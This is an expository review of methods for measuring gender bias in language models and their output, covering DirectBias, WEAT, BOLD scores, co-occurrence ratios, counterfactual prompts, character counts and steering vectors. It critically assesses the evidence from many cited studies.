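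The instructions to the crowd workers also limit what the agreement can show. They were told to ignore professions and look for male or female "words and concepts", with *king*, *beard* and *businessman* among the male examples. One sample text, about musicians who play for the king and his guests, counts as male, although the musicians' gender isn't given. The workers and the program were doing nearly the same task, so their agreement is good evidence that the program recognises gendered words, but not that the texts stereotype anyone.

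### What disappears when words are scored one by one

All three measures ignore word order, so they give the same score to "The nurse thanked the doctor because she was kind" and "The doctor thanked the nurse because she was kind," though *she* probably refers to a different person in each.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, applies the BOLD formulas to other test sets. One of these is WinoBias, which tests whether a program follows stereotypes. Its stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences contain the same occupations and pronouns overall, but the pronouns refer to different occupations. The average Gender-Max of the two halves differed by only 0.002 (p = 0.88). Word scores can therefore be nearly the same for sentences that follow a stereotype and sentences that go against it.

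The score also doesn't reflect negation or attitude. "No woman has ever held this post", "Women should lead the project" and "Women should stay away from the project" all count as female texts. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* notes that biased statements can consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own. Measures based on word lists miss the relations between the words.

The verb in "man the station" also adds to the male side. Names are unreliable too, because with debiased vectors a name counts only if the debiasing treated it as gender-specific. *Mary* may therefore be counted when a rarer woman's name is not.

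Some recent research depends on distinctions that these scores can't make. *Guilt by Association* (2026) compares prompts that attribute a gendered concept to a person with prompts in which the concept only appears in the scene. A word score would treat the two kinds of text as equally gendered. The concept's presence alone shifted models' responses towards the stereotype, and had a large share of the effect that attributing it to someone had.

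*ProText* (2026) is a set of 640 texts for testing how models rewrite a passage. It records how each text refers to its main character and which pronouns it uses, so an evaluator can compare the rewrite with the original's description of that person instead of counting gendered words.

### Ordinary vectors bring in their own associations

Ordinary vectors can capture indirect associations that debiased ones miss, but part of the score then comes from the text the embedding was trained on. If a model writes that a nurse worked nights on a ward, the word *nurse* shifts the score toward female, even though the sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Comparing professions this way is nearly circular, because texts about nursing contain nursing words, and the embedding already places many of those at the female end.

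Longer texts are also more likely to get a false label. If words' cosines with the gender direction were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, about one word in 560 would pass the threshold of 0.25 by chance. A text with 200 different words would then have a 30% chance of getting a false Gender-Max label.

An evaluator can estimate how much of a score comes from the subject matter by swapping the gendered words in each text, such as *she* for *he*, and scoring it again. If the score is a plain average and the swapped words' vectors are symmetrical about zero, half the difference between the two scores comes from those words, and half the sum comes from everything else. If half the sum is large, the score mostly reflects the gender associations that the embedding gives the topic's words.

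Zhang, Wang and colleagues test the measures themselves with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, whose template sentences differ only in the person they mention, such as *my son* or *my daughter*. They conclude that gender polarity has the strongest "instrument bias" of the four kinds of measure they tried, because sentences about women scored higher than sentences about men. But a measure that detects gendered words should score these sentences differently. They leave BOLD's prompts about actors and actresses out of their own analysis because the result would be tautological.

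More worryingly, they also observed that sentences with European American names had a wider spread of gender scores than sentences with African American names. If the two sets of names are equally gendered, the embedding captures gender less well in African American names. A model that wrote about African American women could then appear to write about women less often than it does.

### Recent uses

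Researchers still use BOLD's prompts, but often without its gender scores. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) both use the prompts about gender and race and rate the continuations for sentiment. The second also measures regard, meaning how favourably a text presents a group.

Fixed embeddings ignore sentence context, so they are better suited to output that consists of single words. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* examines the first three words that people, Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral gave in response to each of more than 10,000 cue words. It scores these answers with 12 ready-made embeddings, none trained on the answers. More abstract cues drew answers that leaned more male. Averaged over the embeddings, the correlation between a cue's concreteness and the male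 leaning of the answers was -0.22 for Llama 3, -0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, -0.14 for Mistral and -0.18 for people.

The paper concludes that people and language models have internalised a link between men and abstraction. The embeddings could produce much of this result on their own. In all 12 embeddings, abstract words and phrases already lean male, and an abstract cue such as *justice* is likely to bring up other abstract words such as *law*. A model that named related words without any preference for male ones would show the same correlation. A better test would be whether the answers lean more male than other equally abstract words.

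The choice of embedding also mattered. Of the 60 correlations between cues and answers, 51 were negative and statistically significant, six were not significant, and three were significantly positive. All three positive correlations came from scoring the language models' answers with ConceptNet Numberbatch, an embedding that includes expert-coded knowledge about how concepts are related. The same answers could therefore correlate positively or negatively with the cues depending on the embedding, which is a good reason to use several.

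*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) takes the gender from the prompt instead. It prompts GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a Mistral model to write messages aimed at men or women, and finds the ten nouns and ten adjectives most typical of each. WEAT then measures how closely these words are associated with career or family, and with power or support. Typical words included *smart* and *adventure* for men, and *warm* and *beautiful* for women.

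This design removes the need to guess whom a text addresses. But some words will differ most between any two collections of text, and testing only those words exaggerates the difference between the collections. Randomly shuffling the "men" and "women" labels among the messages, then selecting the top words and running WEAT again, would show how large an effect the selection alone produces.

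## Do a language model's own vectors predict what it writes?

An evaluator with access to a language model's internals can calculate DirectBias from the model's own vectors, without a large collection of answers or an embedding from another source. But a model with strongly gendered vectors doesn't necessarily write gendered text. Researchers have tested the connection between a model's vectors and its text in several ways, mostly with scores other than DirectBias.

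### Which vectors, and how they connect to the output

A language model first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a fixed table of input vectors. This table is a static embedding, so DirectBias is calculated the same way as for word2vec. Each layer of the network then uses the surrounding words to recalculate the vectors, producing contextual vectors.

Only the last layer has a simple mathematical link to the text. To choose the next word, a typical model takes the vector h that its last layer has produced at the current position and calculates its dot product with an output vector o for every word in the vocabulary. Each word's probability is proportional to the exponential of that dot product, so

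log [P(she) / P(he)] = h · (o_she - o_he)

The projection of h onto the difference between the two pronouns' output vectors therefore determines which pronoun is more likely. DirectBias instead uses the vectors of words like *nurse*, which affect h only through the layers in between. Those layers can preserve, discard or reverse a gender leaning.

Contextual vectors also require choices that a static table doesn't. The evaluator has to pick a layer or combine several. In the last layer of GPT-2, where the vectors of random words have cosines near 1 with each other, all occupations would have nearly the same cosine with any g, so DirectBias would mostly measure what their vectors share. The evaluator also has to choose sentences to put the words in, and the rest of each sentence affects the word's vector. Finally, many models split rare words into pieces, each with its own vector. Adding or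 averaging these vectors gives the same cosine, since the results differ only in length, but using only the first piece gives a different one.

### DirectBias on BERT

Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, calculated DirectBias with c = 1 for BERT, a model that fills in missing words. To get each word's vector, they summed the vectors from BERT's last four layers, and if BERT split the word into pieces, they summed the pieces too. They found g by applying PCA to the ten original pairs, centring each pair on its midpoint. For neutral words, they used 320 entries from the original list of occupations, which they note includes *actress*, *nun* and *dad*. They don't mention putting the words in sentences, so BERT apparently received each word on its own.

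BERT's DirectBias score was 0.051, lower than the 0.08 of the Google News vectors. But BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, for which the chance level is 0.029. Relative to chance, the two scores are about the same, at 1.8 times for BERT and 1.7 times for Google News. However, the chance formula assumes evenly spread vectors, and contextual vectors like BERT's are often far from evenly spread.

Babaeianjelodar and colleagues then trained BERT further on ten datasets, each with its own task, and repeated every run 20 times. The score rose most, to 0.127, with RtGender, a collection of online comments. It rose to 0.096 with sentences from linguistics books that BERT had to mark as grammatical or not, but only to 0.063 with a collection of toxic comments. According to the paper's text, eight of the ten datasets raised the score, but its table shows an increase for all ten, although the smallest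 is 0.001.

The paper concludes that a seemingly innocuous dataset can add more gender bias than a toxic one, but the training also taught BERT a task, which may have affected the bias scores more than the text did. The RtGender task was to predict a person's gender from comments, which rewards the model for making gender easy to read from its vectors. It is less clear why grammar exercises would make *surgeon* more male. They may have changed the general spread of the vectors in the upper layers, and a baseline with random word pairs for each version of BERT would have shown whether they did. The experiment also didn't test whether the versions with higher scores produced more stereotyped output.

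### Changing the vectors and checking the text

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, made an early direct test. They changed a model's input vectors during training and measured the text it then wrote. The model was a three-layer recurrent network with 400-dimensional vectors, long out of date now. Normally, training adjusts such a network only to predict the next word. Bordia and Bowman added a penalty for gender in the vectors of neutral words:

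penalty = λ ‖NB‖²

The rows of N are the vectors of the neutral words, and the columns of B are the gender directions, as many as it takes to cover half the variation in the pair differences. ‖NB‖² is the sum of all the squared projections, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With a single direction g it becomes

λ Σ (w · g)² = λ Σ ‖w‖² cos²(w, g)

If every vector had length 1, the penalty would equal DirectBias with c = 2, multiplied by λ and the number of neutral words. But the formula doesn't fix the lengths, so training can also reduce the penalty by shortening the vectors, which doesn't change DirectBias.

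Bordia and Bowman used Penn Treebank (largely news), WikiText-2 (from Wikipedia), and a hundredth of a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. For each value of λ, the trained model wrote about a million words. Bordia and Bowman then calculated each word's log ratio (female to male) from counts of the gendered words within ten words of it. The bias figures below are averages of the absolute values of these ratios. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

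| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the training text | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Bias in generated text, no penalty | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Lowest bias with a penalty | 0.63 (λ = 0.01) | 0.61 (λ = 0.01) | 0.34 (λ = 0.5) |
| Bias at λ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity, no penalty | 62.56 | 67.67 | 118.01 |
| Perplexity at the lowest bias | 62.83 | 67.78 | 116.19 |
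| Perplexity at λ = 1 | 62.63 | 69.56 | 120.55 |

A well-chosen penalty reduced the bias by 13% to 33%, while perplexity rose by less than half a percent on two datasets and fell on the third. This is decent evidence that the gender component of the input vectors affects the text. However, the strongest penalty produced more biased text than no penalty on all three datasets, though it should have reduced the projections the most. Bordia and Bowman suggest that the model becomes unstable, but its perplexity on Penn Treebank was practically normal at λ = 1. They don't report the projections after training, so readers can't plot them against the bias in the text.

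The results also call for caution because the paper gives only one per setting, without a margin of error, and sampling noise inflates an average of absolute values here just as it does in DirectBias. The appendix also lists *wife* among the male words and *husband* among the female ones. This doesn't affect B, which ignores the sign of a difference, but it would make the word counts less accurate if they used the same lists.

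A second version of the measure counts gendered words at any distance but gives less weight to those further away. Bordia and Bowman say that this version shows the same pattern, but their tables support this only for WikiText-2, where the bias fell from 3.48 to 1.88 at λ = 0.01. On Penn Treebank and CNN/Daily Mail, every penalised model scored higher than the unpenalised one. They applied the penalty only to the input vectors in these results, and they acknowledge that the model can still learn gender associations elsewhere.

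### Scores and applications

The best-known negative result is about WEAT, not DirectBias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained word2vec and FastText vectors and made many versions, some less biased than the original and some more. They either removed selected sentences from the training text or moved words such as *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or further apart in the finished embedding. They avoided methods that subtract a gender direction because they expected those to change WEAT without changing behaviour.

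They then built programs on the vectors for two tasks that didn't involve writing text: working out whom a pronoun refers to, in English, and detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish. They measured application bias as the difference in accuracy between groups. Over hundreds of models, they found no relationship between WEAT and application bias that held across tasks and conditions. For pronouns, they found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with FastText. For English hate speech they found none overall, and for gender in Spanish hate speech the only correlation they found was negative.

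This is partly because the two scores often measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis but took the words for WEAT from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the pronoun program's F-score differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

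Studies of language models have found similar results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several internal scores of five models with the models' bias in guessing people's occupations from biographies. Some scores, including a variant of WEAT, correlated strongly with that bias and others much less, partly because they used different template sentences and extracted the vectors differently. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal score correlated strongly with application bias when both were measured on the same dataset, but hardly at all (r² = 0.025) when the internal score was measured on a different one. A strong correlation may therefore show only that the two tests used the same sentences.

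Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, used DirectBias with terms for symptoms of depression, such as *anxiety*, as the neutral words. For the two BERT models, they placed each term in the sentence "X is a synonym of depression" and the gendered words in sentences like "he is a man". They then trained programs to detect depression from patients' hospital notes, and tested them on two versions of each of 312 notes, differing only in the gender of the pronouns.

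The table shows results for a support vector machine (a standard classifier) trained on notes without gendered pronouns. The ratio compares how often the classifier missed depression in the two versions, and a ratio of 1 means it did so equally often in both.

| Vectors | DirectBias | Symptom words lean | Ratio of missed cases | Fewer missed cases for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News word2vec | 0.04 | Female | 0.36 | Women |
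| BioWordVec (medical) | 0.09 | Male | 0.72 | Men |
| BERT | 0.02 | Female | 0.76 | Women |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04 | Male | 0.62 | Men |

The direction of the leaning, which DirectBias discards, predicted which gender the program would favour in all four cases. With random forests, another kind of classifier, it did so in three cases and the fourth was a tie. The size of the score did not predict how unequal the result would be. The Google News vectors had less than half the DirectBias of BioWordVec but a far more unequal result. Four embeddings of different types are too few to establish or rule out a correlation, and the scores for Google News and BERT are below the chance levels for 300 and 768 dimensions.

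When the training notes kept their original pronouns, the generated text leaned the same way as the vectors in only three of the four cases, so the training data can outweigh the vectors. Training on both versions of every note brought the ratio to 0.97 in all four cases without changing the vectors.

### Does a fairer test help DirectBias?

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, argue that mismatched tests are a major reason for the weak correlations. To remove the mismatch, they computed every score on the same sentences and planted the biases in BERT, as in their 2021 experiment. This time they used 100 occupations and 165 template sentences, and planted links to religions and ethnic groups as well as to gender. They trained five models for each of 16 sets of probabilities, 80 in total.

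They tested the models on 113 other templates. As a baseline, they hid the gendered word in a sentence and read off the probabilities that the model gave to the male and female options. This is as close as BERT comes to writing. They compared the baseline and the planted bias with DirectBias, RIPA and SEAT, a version of WEAT for whole sentences. These are the correlations for gender:

| Score | With the planted bias | With the model's word choice |
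|---|---|---|
| DirectBias | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| RIPA | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| SEAT | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| The model's word choice | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row sets a standard for the others, because planted biases that a model learned imperfectly can't fully show up in its output. SEAT meets that standard, but DirectBias falls short of it and accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the model's word choice (0.37 squared), even though both used the same sentences. DirectBias's correlation with the planted bias was 0.17 for ethnicity and -0.10 for religion. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the models may represent attributes with more than two groups in a more complex way than cosines can capture.

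DirectBias was, however, more consistent than SEAT. Between models with the same planted biases, its scores differed by 36% on average, compared with 136% for SEAT, whose values were small and often changed sign. The study therefore supports internal scores in general fairly well, but DirectBias only weakly. The choice of g may be part of the reason, since a few outlying pairs can dominate the PCA in BERT. Schröder and colleagues also caution that their results don't transfer directly to applications.

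This is still disputed. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that an internal bias score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

### When the sentence states the gender

Contextual vectors ought to reflect the sentence, so *plumber* should lean female in "She is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this with a BERT model that they trained from scratch on about 26 million words of Dutch books. They took a gender direction from a linear classifier that separated the vectors of female and male words in ordinary sentences with over 92% accuracy. Instead of computing DirectBias, they projected job titles from 5,148 short sentences onto this direction and checked whether the sign of each projection matched the gender of the person in the sentence.

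The sign matched in 82.5% of sentences that fit a stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against one. Much of the success came from word endings. Dutch has female forms such as *directrice* ("director"), but people also use the unmarked form, *directeur*, for women. In sentences about women in typically male jobs, the sign was right for 83% of the female forms and 9% of the unmarked ones.

Turning the accuracies for unmarked job titles into the share of vectors on the male side shows how little the subject of the sentence mattered:

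| Unmarked job title | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male job | 93% on the male side | 91% on the male side |
| Typically female job | 40% on the male side | 40% on the male side |

A vector can move towards the female side without crossing zero, so a test that checks only signs may miss some effect of the subject. The zero point is also uncertain, because the published formula for the projection leaves out a constant that the classifier used. A misplaced zero could inflate the male share in every cell of the table, but it wouldn't easily explain why the two columns are so similar.

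Klein and colleagues conclude that context often fails to correct what the model has learned about an occupation, but they didn't test what the model would write next. The word *zij* (she) has its own vector in the sentence, and the model can use that vector directly in later layers or when processing later words. So it could keep a male-leaning vector for *plumber* and still continue with the right pronoun.

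### Gender directions in larger models

More recent work measures the vector just before the model writes. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) studied eight chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave each model a sentence, asked which gender the sentence described, and subtracted the total probability of male answers from that of female answers. They defined the gender direction as the difference between the average vectors for female and male answers, after subtracting the average for neutral answers and giving clear-cut answers more weight.

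On new sentences, the projection correlated with the difference in probability at 0.85 to 0.98, depending on the model. That is far better than any DirectBias result, but the test was much easier. Cyberey and colleagues had built the direction from the same kind of probabilities, for the same question, and they chose the layer that worked best. For three models this was layer 37 of 40, close to the end, where the projection is linked almost directly to the next word.

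Moving vectors along the direction changes the output. Removing each vector's projection onto it reduced the typical gap between female and male probabilities from 0.49–0.65 to 0.02–0.37. A high correlation didn't guarantee a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.98, but about half of its gap remained.

The direction also worked on other tasks, with some adjustment. When the smallest model filled in a missing pronoun, the projection still correlated with its choice at 0.82. But most projections were on the female side, even for sentences where the model was more likely to choose *he*, so zero no longer meant neutral. The researchers had to subtract the average vector of the new sentences before removing the direction worked well.

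In their closest test of actual writing, they asked the same small model what a person with a given first name does at a hospital or in the tech industry. Before they removed the gender projection, *nurse* and *doctor* showed the largest gaps between women's and men's names in healthcare, and *software engineer* and *product manager* showed the largest in technology. Removing it narrowed most of the largest gaps. This shows that the direction influences stereotyped text, but not that a model with larger projections writes more stereotyped text than another, which an evaluator would need to know to rank models.

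In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) applied the method to decisions. For credit scoring, they gave a model a loan applicant's profile without a gender, shifted the model's internal vector in steps from the male to the female end, and recorded the probability that it would call the applicant a bad risk. They used the slope of that probability as the measure of the model's sensitivity to gender. Writing "male" or "female" in the profile changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers by less than 1 percentage point, but shifting the vector gave a sensitivity of about 5 points, with a worse rating at the male end. For university admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found little bias.

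A push of this kind shows what a model would do if its internal gender signal changed, but real applications may never change it that much. Cyberey and colleagues respond that results from ordinary prompt tests moved closer to their estimates when the prompts contained strong indirect cues to gender. The same research group developed the method and produced this evidence, and it tested single answers rather than longer texts.

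They also give a geometric condition for an unbiased decision. If a model judges credit risk mainly by projecting its internal vector onto a direction v_risk, then gender has no effect when

v_risk · v_gender ≈ 0

DirectBias also checks whether vectors are perpendicular to the gender direction, but it uses the vectors of words the evaluator has chosen. Here the other vector comes from the decision, so a large dot product means that moving along the gender direction will change the answer.

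## What do measures taken directly on generated text show?

An evaluator can also measure gender bias in generated text without word vectors. The measures below need only a model's answers, and each assesses a different property from DirectBias.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| DirectBias | How far do supposedly neutral words lean towards either gender, on average? |
| Co-occurrence score | How much more common is a word near female terms than near male ones? |
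| Counterfactual prompting | Does an answer change when only the gender in the prompt changes? |
| Character count | How often does the model make a character in a given job a woman? |

### Words near female and male terms

The co-occurrence score that Bordia and Bowman used on generated text is the log ratio of a word's share of all the words near female terms to its share of those near male terms. Suppose a model's stories contain 40,000 words within ten places of a female term such as *she*, and 80,000 within ten places of a male term. With invented counts for three occupations, the scores are:

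| Word | Count near female terms | Count near male terms | Ratio of shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | 60 (0.15%) | 30 (0.0375%) | 4 | 1.39 |
| *teacher* | 40 (0.10%) | 80 (0.10%) | 1 | 0 |
| *engineer* | 20 (0.05%) | 120 (0.15%) | 1/3 | -1.10 |

*Teacher* occurs twice as often near male terms as near female terms, but it scores zero because male terms have twice as many neighbours in total. A zero means that the word occurs near male and female terms in the same proportion as words in the text overall. Doubling all the female counts would leave every score unchanged, so the score can't show whether a model writes about more women overall.

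As printed, Bordia and Bowman's formula divides by the frequency of the gendered terms a second time. This would shift every score by the same constant, here 0.69 towards female, so the plain shares are safer to use.

Bordia and Bowman also fitted a straight line to predict each word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. The slope was 0.40 for the unmodified model trained on Penn Treebank, although the average absolute score was almost as high in the generated text as in the training text. The slope and the published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.44, so the training scores account for less than a fifth of the variation between words in the generated text. The rest must be some mixture of counting noise and new associations.

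Nearness is also only a rough guide to whom a word describes, since "the nurse thanked him" puts *nurse* near a male term. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) reduce this problem by counting a three-sentence passage only if it contains terms for only one gender. Their automatic counts correlated strongly with human judgements for eight professions in Wikipedia.

### Changing only the gender in the prompt

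In counterfactual prompting, an evaluator sends a model two versions of a prompt that differ only in gender and compares the answers. For example, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) used 6,000 requests for negotiation advice that varied only in the user's gender, age and occupation, and matched every woman with a man of the same age and job. This tests how a model treats people, which DirectBias can't do, because the associations of *nurse* or *engineer* in a large collection of text don't depend on who asked the question.

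Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, applied the method to 434 real questions about education, jobs, investments and health from Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch. They made a female and a male version of each question, for example by adding "for a woman" to one about applying to medical school at 27. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 7B, which newer models have since replaced.

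They looked for a difference in the amount of information, which they call entropy bias. Their main measure was Shannon entropy:

H = -Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the answer's words that are x. Entropy is low when an answer keeps repeating a few words and high when it uses a large vocabulary evenly. Two other measures of vocabulary depend less on the answer's length.

The researchers first collected one answer to each version and compared the female and male averages for each subject, model and measure. Only one of the 48 comparisons reached p < 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two. They then collected 50 answers to each version and tested every question separately. The share of questions with a significant difference ranged from 1% to 38%, depending on the subject, model and measure.

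Prabhune and colleagues call such differences rare. That description fits GPT-4 Turbo, whose average of 6% is close to the 5% expected by chance, but it fits Llama 3 on health (30% to 38%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo on jobs (13% to 31%) less well. Some questions got more varied answers in the female version and others in the male version, so the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. Some of the health differences may also be medically appropriate, since the questions covered topics like hair loss and hypothyroidism.

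Entropy doesn't measure the content of the advice. Two answers can have equally varied vocabularies even if one recommends better-paid jobs. In one example from Prabhune and colleagues, Llama 3 suggested jobs with higher median salaries to the man, but a few chosen examples can't show how common this is.

They also had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair contained more information. It picked the man's answer more often in 14 of the 16 combinations of subject and model, and in 81% of the pairs for Llama 3 on health. But the published procedure always puts the man's answer first. If GPT-4o tends to pick the first of two similar texts, the results would look much the same. Showing each pair in both orders would have distinguished between the two explanations.

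The result also depends on which feature of the answers researchers compare. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found stereotypical gender differences in the persuasive language of all 13. That study, too, used GPT-4o as a judge.

A more general problem is that any change of wording can change an answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) shows that the differences after a gender swap are often no larger than those after harmless rewording. Repeating a prompt 50 times, as Prabhune and colleagues did, measures the randomness of the answers but not their sensitivity to wording. To measure that sensitivity, an evaluator needs a third version of each prompt with a trivial change unrelated to gender.

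### Who gets the job in the story

Counting characters by gender shows whom a model puts in a job when the prompt leaves the gender open. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation, and to give that character's full name. The models, now superseded, were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Gemini, three of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.2 3B. Each wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, for a total of almost 80,000. A program inferred the characters' gender from their names, and it was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories checked by hand.

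Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men made up at least 80% in only five. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics, depending on the model.

For each model, Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the ranking with two others, one from labour statistics and one from people's ratings of how male each occupation seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.70 means that the rankings agree on 85% of pairs. All ten models' rankings were closer to people's ratings (tau of 0.46 to 0.74) than to the labour statistics (0.34 to 0.66).

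Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than they follow the labour market. This holds only for the order of the occupations, and the differences in tau are modest, at 0.03 to 0.12. The labour statistics are also less detailed than the ratings, because they give one figure for occupations such as *writer* and *author* that the ratings separate. In the overall share of men, the models were about five points further from the ratings than from the labour statistics in every case.

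The paper suggests that the surplus of women comes from the fine-tuning that makes models helpful and inoffensive. Its evidence is that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without such training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in almost every other way.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) offers a better test because it compares saved versions of one model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of training. For 15 occupations, the odds that a character was female were 2.3 times the base model's odds after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. A 3.1-fold increase in odds would raise a 50% share of female characters to 76%. The occupational stereotypes remained, with carpenters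 and mechanics the least likely to be women.

The first jump may be partly due to a difference in prompts, because the base model can't follow instructions and was given a first-person description to continue instead. The margins of error for the three later stages overlap widely, so the rise from 2.3 to 3.1 could be chance. The base model also already overrepresented women relative to labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations considered for the study, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

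Gadhia and colleagues also ran a counterfactual version, in which the prompt stated the character's gender. Each later stage made the stories about men more varied in content, by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.3 standard deviations after the first of these stages and indistinguishable from zero after the other two. Counting male and female characters would not have revealed this difference, which largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

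### More women in the same order

An average of absolute values can't detect what Chen and colleagues found, as a simple example shows. Suppose each of three models writes equal numbers of stories about nurses, teachers and mechanics, and every character adds the same number of gendered words. The table gives each model's share of women in each job and its average absolute co-occurrence score across the three jobs. In every job, the odds that a character is a woman are four times as high for model B as for model A. Model C reverses model A's stereotype.

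| Model | Nurses | Teachers | Mechanics | Women overall | Tau with the stereotype | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 1 | 0.92 |
| B | 94% | 80% | 50% | 75% | 1 | 1.03 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | -1 | 0.92 |

The average hardly changes between A and B, although the share of women rises from half to three quarters. It is identical for A and C, which have opposite stereotypes. DirectBias would also give A and C the same value if projections onto a gender direction were proportional to the co-occurrence scores, as they are for a single gender pair when skip-gram training is perfect. Adding the signed average wouldn't distinguish A from C, because it is zero for both.

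Two numbers from the character counts distinguish all three models: the overall share of women, and how closely the order of the occupations matches the stereotype. The ten models in Chen and colleagues' study resemble model B.

### Prompts and classifiers

Other studies of characters found a much smaller surplus of women, or none. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models described workers in 41 occupations. Women were modestly overrepresented compared with labour statistics, but men were overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gap of only about 2% between women and men in stories about 25 occupations. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 360 ChatGPT stories about nine professions had slightly more men than women. The studies used different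 models, prompts and occupations, so no single figure describes how language models in general assign gender.

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models differently worded prompts about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probabilities of *he*, *she* and *they*. Some versions mentioned gender, for instance by asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word", and some were phrased as instructions. For most models, such changes moved about half of the total probability from one pronoun to another. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias made *he* less likely and *they* more likely. Making gender more prominent in the prompts of two published tests shifted the bias scores and sometimes reversed them.

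Asking for a gendered pronoun differs from asking for a word, so some change is to be expected. The story prompt that Chen and colleagues used has less of this problem because it doesn't mention gender, but it requires a full name, which nearly forces a choice of gender. A model that often reuses a few women's names would write mostly about women whatever the occupation.

Errors in classifying the characters matter most where one gender is rare. Gadhia and colleagues used a language model to classify the character's gender in each story. When the prompt had stated the gender, the model assigned the wrong one in 5.5% of stories and neither gender in 4.0%. At that rate, an occupation with no women would appear to be about 6% female. Counting pronouns would have been worse, since 16% of these stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. A co-occurrence score that relies on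 pronouns would miss those stories too.

### Unbiased compared with what?

If 30% of the engineers in a model's stories are women, whether that is biased depends on what one compares it with. Bommasani and Liang build this choice into their definition, in which social bias is the distance between the observed associations and a stated reference. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure how strongly a concept such as *engineer* is associated with each group.
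2. Divide by the total, so that the associations become shares p that add up to 1.
3. Add up the absolute differences between these shares and the reference shares p₀.

With made-up figures for the labour force and the training data, the same 30% gives three different results:

| Reference | Women in the reference | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.40 |
| Labour statistics | 16% | 0.28 |
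| Training data | 25% | 0.10 |

The distance has no sign, so the table does not show that women are underrepresented by the first standard and overrepresented by the other two. Evaluators should also report the direction of the difference.

The case for equal shares is strongest in fiction. An unnamed engineer in a story can be a man or a woman without making the story inaccurate, and equal shares avoid reproducing today's inequalities. Equal shares are a poor standard for text meant to describe the actual workforce.

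Labour statistics suit that kind of text, and they can show whether a model exaggerates a real imbalance. But they vary by country and year and usually cover only two genders, and a model that reproduces existing inequality would score perfectly against them. Gadhia and colleagues use them as a reference point and state that models need not match them.

Bommasani and Liang also used labour statistics to test the measures. They scored 104 professions in word embeddings from each decade of the twentieth century and in modern ones. Their own measure, which averages vectors, correlated significantly with employment in every setting, while the measure by Bolukbasi and colleagues often did not. They suspect that the first principal component is unreliable for such fine-grained trends. Rekabsaz and colleagues, however, calculated projections onto it that did track the workforce.

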